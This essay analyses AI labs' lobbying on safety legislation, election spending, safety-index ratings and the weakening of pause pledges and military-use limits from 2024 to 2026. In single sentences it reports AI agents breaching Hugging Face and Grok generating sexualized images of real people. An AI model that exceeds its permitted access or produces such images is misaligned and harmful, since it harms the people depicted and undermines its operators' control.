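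But financial interest doesn't explain the support from Anthropic and xAI, which would have faced the same duties. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI that May, yet it opposed the bill while Musk supported it. Anthropic and xAI might have hoped to slow larger rivals or improve their reputations. Still, their leaders were among the most outspoken about the risk of catastrophe, so their support is some evidence that a leader's fear of AI can affect a lab's lobbying.

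Some people with little financial stake in the bill opposed it, as the ideological explanation predicts, but not because they accepted human replacement. Dean Ball, who detests the idea that AI will inevitably take over, attacked the bill in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* more than two years before he joined OpenAI. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime advocate of AI that serves people, feared it would hurt university research, though she also had some financial interest because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup.

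Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, so it could miss a small, dangerous model while burdening a large one used for harmless work. He also worried that it would give the public a false sense of security. He may have been thinking of how much tax the industry pays in California, but he could have held these objections without any attachment to the industry.

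### How good were the objections?

The objection about open models was the strongest. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards. The final bill required a developer to shut down only copies it controlled, but the developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause a catastrophe. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its best models. Universities and small companies would then have lost access to them, and fewer outsiders could have studied their flaws. Supporters could answer that nobody should publish a model with a serious chance of enabling a biological attack.

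The objection that the bill would hurt startups was weaker, because a company that can spend $100 million training one model is not small. Someone who modified another company's model would have become responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million. Startups still had some reason to worry, since many built products on Meta's free models.

A related argument is that regulation protects large companies from competition. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) makes this argument about federal legislation. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones can. But it fits SB 1047 badly, because three of the largest companies tried to stop the bill.

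Companies also complained about conflicting state rules. The problem was partly speculative in 2024 but has become more serious. A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, while a federal draft from June 2026 called for audits twice a year. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal. All three would have to pay for the same evaluations, so the burden alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

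A national standard would resolve conflicts between state rules, but only if Congress passed one. A company that wanted consistency should accept a strong federal rule in place of the state ones, whereas a company that wanted no rules would be happy for Congress to preempt state rules without replacing them.

### Lighter laws and softer opposition

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to have safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules, and said afterward that it was pleased with the result. Meta called the law a positive step.

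The companies became friendlier as the burden on them fell, as we would expect if they were acting out of financial interest. The change also fits honest disagreement, because SB 53 dealt with several of the objections to SB 1047. Li had helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53.

Andreessen Horowitz was harder to satisfy. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised parts of SB 53 but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, and warned that it could squeeze out startups. Most of the law exempts smaller developers, so it would cost most of the firm's startups nothing. The firm's opposition therefore looks ideological, though an investor in hundreds of technology companies also has a financial reason to resist a precedent for regulation.

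New York followed a similar course with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to SB 53 that December, without the ban and with a maximum fine of $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law.

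### The campaign to override state laws

While these bills were moving through state legislatures, much of the industry was asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass one too. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times, calling it too blunt. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

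The moratorium would have overridden state laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard. The companies that lobbied for it must therefore have wanted more than consistent rules, unless they expected Congress to write some later. Microsoft's role is surprising because in 2023 it had proposed federal licensing of the most capable models.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia defied the White House, campaigned against money from AI super PACs and won his race for a State Senate seat in June 2026.

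In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, made the same "bootlegger" charge against Anthropic, accusing it of frightening people to capture its regulators. The charge is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for SB 53, which spares its smaller competitors.

### Money on both sides

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network started with $100 million and planned to oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) said part of the network's purpose was to quash a philosophical debate about whether AI might overpower humanity. That was the newspaper's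 interpretation, and the network itself talked more about innovation and China.

Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). A tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed shows only $75.1 million for the network's super PACs. Some of the difference may have been pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

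Commercial interest alone could explain the sums. Andreessen Horowitz announced $15 billion in new investment funds in January 2026, and $50 million is about 0.3% of that. An investor could justify spending that much for even a small chance of friendlier laws.

Brockman's donations are also hard to connect to successionism. In 2018 he warned his co-founders that it wouldn't matter who won the race if everyone died. Someone who still held that view could fund Leading the Future because they thought state laws would slow OpenAI without making anyone safer, or because they owned a large stake in the company.

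A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the gift could free other donors' money for campaigns.

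The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation.

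Leading the Future spent money against Bores after Hochul had signed the weakened RAISE Act and OpenAI had accepted it, so defeating him would not have changed New York's law. But his defeat could have frightened other legislators, a tactic the network copied from the cryptocurrency industry. If Bores had won, he could also have pushed for a stricter law in Congress. The spending therefore fits a commercial strategy as well as it fits ideological anger.

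Leading the Future pulled back when voters turned against AI. According to Sledge, only 5% of what AI super PACs had spent directly on races by late October went to contested general elections. This suggests a business motive, since a business would try not to offend the next Congress, while committed ideologues might have kept fighting despite public opposition.

The network spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive general election, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle, as Stan reports, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

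White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for crypto and AI super PACs in the first twelve competitive races that news organizations called. Most of the super PACs' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so this count is only a rough guide to how effective AI money was. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races also lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives more weight to anger about data centers, which is different from concern about human extinction.

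### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have set federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state ones. It would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer groups objected. In July, the two representatives introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

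On September 10, OpenAI asked Congress to require safety testing, including evaluations before a company deploys a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Five days later Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside audits. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) calls OpenAI the company most supportive of separate Senate talks about a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

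OpenAI had taken widely different positions on AI regulation by then. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman said that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous. His belief that humans and machines will merge stayed constant, so it can't explain these reversals, but changing circumstances can. By September 2026, for example, OpenAI faced public anger over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, and both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would have overridden state laws.

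Safety groups did not want that bargain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in writing to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards that states would remain free to exceed (ARI, 2026).

Anthropic's own proposal suggests that a leader's worry about AI doesn't guarantee strong lobbying for safety. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and the public,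 but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of failing to block the model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's business interests. But the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from government contracts that February, in the dispute over military uses of Claude, so the company had reason to fear that officials with the power to block models would use it as punishment. Someone who cared only about safety might share that fear. The draft was also stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the company would revise the preemption language because it was "not precise enough".

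*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress by December 4. None would override stronger state laws, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the labs and let officials limit how quickly AI capabilities grow.

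| Company | Resisted | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | The final RAISE Act; audits in the FRONTIER Act |
| Google | SB 1047; reportedly state AI laws in general, through the 2025 moratorium | A federal standards body, which Hassabis proposed |
| Meta | SB 1047; reportedly state AI laws in general, through the moratorium | SB 53, after it became law |
| Microsoft | Reportedly state AI laws in general, through the moratorium | Federal licensing, in 2023 |
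| xAI | A California law on disclosing training data, which it challenged in court | SB 1047, through Musk |
| Anthropic | The first version of SB 1047; the moratorium | The amended SB 1047, with reservations; SB 53; its own federal draft |

No frontier lab is known to have taken a position on the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act when the bill still overrode state laws, so its response to the revised version will help show whether it wanted the audits or the override. Labs also now have less to lose by supporting audits, because a law would partly require what they already have to do. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

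The SAFE AI Act is a harder test of the promises to keep humans in charge, because officials could use it to stop labs from fully automating AI research. That would interfere with plans at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the week of the comparison, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". If the labs follow their financial interest, OpenAI will oppose limits on automated research despite that call, and Anthropic will oppose them too.

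### What ideology added

Ideology had little visible effect on the arguments that opponents made to lawmakers and voters. Their letters about SB 1047 discussed startups, open models and jobs. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement from part of the Leading the Future network that promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not artificial intelligence. The donors may still have had ideological motives that their advertisements left out, since campaigns use whatever message works.

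Accelerationism probably did more to recruit allies. It gave engineers and founders a reason to care about a bill that would never have applied to them, and it recast a dispute over audits as a fight between builders and people who wanted to stop progress. Y Combinator could find startups to sign a letter partly because Tan and many founders already held accelerationist views. But those startups also depended on investors and free models, so they may have signed partly for financial reasons.

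The effect on appointments is harder to judge. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI, and the administration's opposition to state laws closely matched the firm's. But Andreessen already had access to politicians of both parties. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, listened to him and had invited him to a forum on AI. Rich investors usually get such access whatever they believe, and neither Krishnan nor Sacks is known for welcoming human replacement.

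The best evidence that ideology drove opposition to AI safety bills is how hard Andreessen Horowitz fought them. OpenAI and Meta had to obey SB 53, yet they accepted it more readily than the investment firm, whose companies were mostly exempt. Fear of stricter laws could explain some of that difference, but OpenAI and Meta had at least as much to fear. Andreessen's belief that delaying AI kills people would explain the rest. Because that belief is about saving human lives, it isn't evidence that opponents of the bills wanted machines to replace humans.

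## Do safety ratings follow leaders' attitudes?

Lobbying is only one part of safety conduct, and a lab that supports safety laws may still test its models badly. Outside ratings cover more of what labs do and use the same scale for every lab. If leaders who oppose human replacement run safer labs, those labs should get better ratings.

One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, is the physicist who witnessed Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk.

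### How the index works

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, not including Microsoft. The institute chose them based on how capable their models are and their continued investment, and to include North America, Europe and Asia. Staff gathered evidence until June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays people who find safety flaws and how many safety papers it has published. They used public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a survey.

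The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The seven reviewers were six academics and the founder of a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. They gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

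| Company | Score | Leader's documented attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Dario Amodei rejects AI government but would hand over some decisions; some staff reportedly favor a wider handover |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Sam Altman favors a merge and opposes handover |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | None established for Demis Hassabis, who has warned of extinction |
| Meta | 1.32 | None established for Mark Zuckerberg; his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejects handover |
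| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | None established for Peng Zhang |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | None established |
| xAI | 0.65 | Elon Musk opposes replacement but expects AI to end up in charge |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | None established for Liang Wenfeng, who rarely speaks in public |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | None established for Arthur Mensch, who does not believe in AGI |

The scores don't follow the leaders' attitudes as the claim predicts. Musk has warned about human extinction for more than a decade, but xAI failed. Anthropic came first, although its rivals accuse it of wanting to hand society over to AI. Z.ai's Zhang is the only one of the nine chief executives who signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it. Yet his company has no public safety framework and got an F for existential safety.

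The reviewers graded the companies months before the November dispute over handover, so the promises leaders made during it could not have affected the scores.

The existential safety grades are the most relevant to human replacement, because they cover plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is smallest in this domain and largest in governance, where Anthropic got a B and xAI an F. Anthropic's overall lead therefore comes more from things like whistleblowing rules than from better plans for keeping AI under control. But the scale may hide some differences, since a company can't score lower than an F.

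### What else could explain the spread

Competition alone can't explain such a wide spread in safety scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI sell similar products in the same country under the same laws, so if competition forced every lab down to the same minimum, they would score about the same. Competition could still explain part of the spread, because it puts different pressure on each lab. xAI started late and had to catch up, while the top three scorers are also among the strongest labs and have more to spend on safety.

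When every company got a D or an F for existential safety in the previous edition, Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). That could explain why all the labs do badly, but not why some do much worse than others.

Leaders' estimates of the danger fit the scores better than their attitudes toward replacement. The chief executives of the top three labs all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the institute lists none of the other six chief executives as signatories. Mensch, who calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", runs the company that came last. Musk is again the exception, because his lab scored two grade points away from Amodei's even though their estimates are similar. Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, not far below Amodei's estimate of roughly 25% for a catastrophe.

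This fit comes partly from how the index works. One indicator is how openly a company's leaders discuss catastrophic risks, so signing the statement can itself improve the company's grade. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, also initiated the statement.

Staff may matter more than the chief executive's beliefs. Between 2023 and May 2026, the institute counted 46 technical safety papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and none from xAI. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and could recruit people who shared their concern, so it is hard to separate the staff's influence from the founders'. Still, a founder's concern seems to make little difference without a team to act on it.

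Safety ratings only partly match company age. The three lowest-rated companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and a new company has had less time to write policies and build a safety team. But Anthropic is only about two years older and scored higher, while Alibaba Cloud, which dates from 2009, scored below 1.

A lab's customers could also affect its safety rating. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may want to see test results before they buy, while Meta and xAI reach many users through their own social networks. OpenAI fits this explanation less well, since it has a very large consumer business and still came second.

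### Reassuring words

The reviewers found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' business practices and actions on legislation. They were most critical of Google DeepMind and xAI. Hassabis often speaks about the dangers of AI, but the reviewers called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". For example, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois law that requires independent audits, but a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. Hassabis doesn't run Google's lobbying, though, so he may be sincere but have little influence over it.

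The reviewers contrasted Musk's personal support for SB 1047 with xAI's silence on most other policy questions. Musk's warnings about extinction are reassuring only to people who take them as a sign that his own lab will be careful.

The case against OpenAI is more mixed. The reviewers criticized it for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month and for its connection to the super PAC network Leading the Future. They also said it had opposed SB 53, although the evidence the institute gave them listed no public stance on that bill. OpenAI had only asked for an easier way to comply.

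This finding doesn't cover Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute describes a similar gap there. Amodei's warnings have become sharper, while the company has weakened its promise to stop on its own. Even at the lab with the best score, then, leaders' words are a poor guide to what the lab does.

### How far to trust the grades

xAI did not answer the survey, although it had answered the previous one. The five companies that did respond took the top five places. Responding earns credit directly, and it also lets a company describe practices it has not published. Google's whistleblowing policy isn't public, for instance, but it scored 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic's public one, because Google had described it in survey answers.

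Responding to the survey probably wouldn't have lifted xAI above Meta. Even if a response had raised xAI's governance grade from an F to Google DeepMind's C-, its overall score would have been about 0.93, still well below Meta's. A response also couldn't have changed xAI's F for current harms, which it got largely because Grok had made sexualized images of real people. The reviewers used xAI's August 2025 safety framework, though the company had revised it that December. The newer version might have slightly improved its D for frameworks.

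The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. It issued the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and endorsing that call is one of the 37 indicators. This could count against any company trying to build superintelligence, but it doesn't obviously favor Anthropic over xAI. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so favoritism toward a donor would have helped his lab. The reviewers may even have been harder on Anthropic in one respect, because they explicitly weighed military work only in its case. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use.

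Companies can also raise their grades by publishing more, and a lab that did excellent work in private would score badly. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

Still, publication doesn't explain how the main labs rank. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would finish in the same order without the information sharing domain. Their order is also nearly the same for current harms, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie, and those grades depend more on benchmarks and known incidents than on documents. Promises alone don't seem to raise a lab's score much either. Mistral came last despite signing the European Union's code of practice for AI, and Meta came fourth after refusing to sign it.

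### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only what companies commit to in their published frameworks. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

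| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |

Anthropic again came first and xAI last among the five labs with American owners, but the differences were smaller and Anthropic barely beat OpenAI. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind because it set out specific scenarios for how a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind left itself more discretion.

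xAI did as well as Google DeepMind at identifying and analyzing risks. Its 5% for treating them, meaning safeguards and security, was the lowest of all twelve companies. This is what one might expect from a company that shares its founder's fears but has committed to doing very little about them.

The median score was 18%, but a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and such a company would score 75%. Race dynamics are a poor explanation for this gap, because appointing an executive to oversee risk takes no computing power away from research. But that executive might delay a launch, which could be why most companies don't have one.

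These scores are not an independent check on the index, because Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators and evidence the institute used for its own framework grades. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third with 24%. The scores describe written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore. They also predate the February 2026 rewrite in which Anthropic weakened its pause pledge.

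### Why five labs can't settle it

Five labs can be ranked in 120 orders. If leaders' attitudes had nothing to do with safety, a ranking of the five leaders would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching their labs' safety scores perfectly. A perfect match would be weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because there is no agreed way to rank the leaders. Someone who tried ten plausible rankings would have up to a 1 in 12 chance of finding a perfect match by luck.

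The correlation between leaders' attitudes and their labs' safety ratings depends heavily on where Musk is ranked. A ranking by how firmly the leaders seem to side with humanity could put Musk first, followed by Zuckerberg, Hassabis, Altman (because he favors a merge) and Amodei (because of the reports about his staff). This is the exact reverse of the index, a rank correlation of −1, which would suggest that the most pro-human leaders run the least careful labs. But Musk has also said that AI, not humans, will be in charge in the long term. Moving him to last place for that reason, and keeping the others in the same order, makes the correlation exactly 0.

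Following the same labs over time avoids this problem because nobody has to rank their leaders. United Nations University reported that Meta got an F and xAI a D- in the 2024 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06. xAI's score then fell by almost half in a year, although Musk still opposed human replacement.

Meta did change leaders. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic of existential risk, left in November 2025. Wang, who had warned before joining Meta that superintelligence could help people engineer biological weapons, now leads its AI work. The reviewers noticed that Meta took extreme risks more seriously after the change. Its score rose by 0.26 between the summers of 2025 and 2026, but Google DeepMind's rose by 0.25 without a change of chief executive.

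## Why did labs with different leaders weaken the same promises?

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause and relaxed their limits on military work. Their leaders talk about humanity's future in very different ways. Dario Amodei would hand some important decisions to AI, Sam Altman favors merging humans with AI, Demis Hassabis warns of extinction, and Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal superintelligence. Since the labs made similar changes despite these differences, a shared pressure is a more likely cause than their leaders' attitudes.

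### The pledges and their exceptions

Anthropic published the first pause pledge in September 2023, in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

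When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it said in a footnote that it might lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk.

Anthropic went much further on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It described a "collective action problem": if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had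 not happened yet.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to delay until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which the race models predict the least safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still includes the appendix on competitors.

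In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must get an outside review when a report on highly capable models leaves out important details. If it justifies a decision to proceed mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to hide a dangerous decision, but they don't forbid it from making one.

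Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for easing its safety restrictions, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

People who had relied on the pledge were angry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic had made it easy to think it was committing to pause unilaterally. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks competitive pressure is an oversimplified but not wrong explanation of the change.

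OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised to deploy a model only if its risk was medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing one only if its risk was high or below. On April 15, 2025, it added that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it might adjust its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

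From the start, Meta's pledge depended on what rivals' models could do. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. The promise would not apply if a rival's model already enabled the same attack.

| Company | Original pledge | Later change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | October 2024: exception for a reckless rival; February 2026: delay only under conditions about competitors | Total risk depends on all developers |
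| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development at critical risk, no deployment at high risk | April 2025: may adjust safeguards after a rival's risky release | A rival's release could change the overall danger |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: pause, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adoption may depend on other companies | One company's safeguards achieve little if others don't adopt them |
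| Meta | February 2025: stop development at critical risk | Weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute | None known |

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade the labs for the Future of Life Institute, says companies are now planning to release models "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies, since OpenAI would still have to be more careful than the rival it was responding to. But he is right that a company could now release a model its earlier rules would have stopped.

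### Did the changes follow rivals' releases?

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Fifteen days later, Google made its safeguards conditional on other companies' conduct. But Donald Trump also returned to office on January 20 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, so political pressure on labs eased just as competition increased.

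OpenAI added its clause three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. This timing is weak evidence that Google's release prompted the change, because labs release models so often. If each of four rivals releases a notable model at random times, averaging one every three months, there is a 74% chance that at least one did so in the month before any given date.

Anthropic's changes don't follow any particular release. It wrote its exception for reckless rivals before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and it justified the 2026 rewrite with a situation it expected but had not yet seen. If competition caused the changes, Anthropic was mostly responding to what it thought its rivals would do.

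The labs may also have weakened their pledges when they did because keeping them was about to get harder. Companies made most of these promises while the danger threshold was far away, when a pledge to pause demanded almost nothing of them. Anthropic did act on its policy in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. It added stronger protections and released the model. The safeguards it now recommends for AI that automates research are much more demanding, and include security that even well-funded state attackers would struggle to get past. This explanation overlaps with competition, though, since a lab loses far less by pausing if nobody can overtake it.

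Imitation may have contributed too. Once one respected lab has written an exception for rivals into its policy, other labs can do the same with less embarrassment. Labs would then make similar changes one after another even if competitive pressure stayed constant.

### The return to military work

The four companies also reversed their positions on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. That June, Anthropic began to let selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. In November Meta allowed American defense agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of them.

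Google followed on February 4, 2025, when it removed from its AI principles the promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It published its revised safety framework the same day. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika defended the change by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Eleven years earlier, DeepMind's founders, including Hassabis, had made a ban on military use a condition of selling their company to Google. A leader's conviction had shaped the original rule but did not keep it in place.

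In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026, eight AI companies had agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that companies once broadly prohibited such work but that this has changed.

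Competition between labs explains these reversals less well than it explains the weaker pause pledges, because refusing a defense contract doesn't slow a lab's research. The money was modest too, since $200 million was about 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the time. Political favor probably mattered more, as did a sincere belief that China's army would use AI anyway. Competition still made refusal look pointless, because a rival would take the contract.

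### Positions that one lab held alone

Anthropic has at least three times given up something substantial that its rivals were free to take, so competition does not determine everything a lab does. But two of those cases also show how far Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals.

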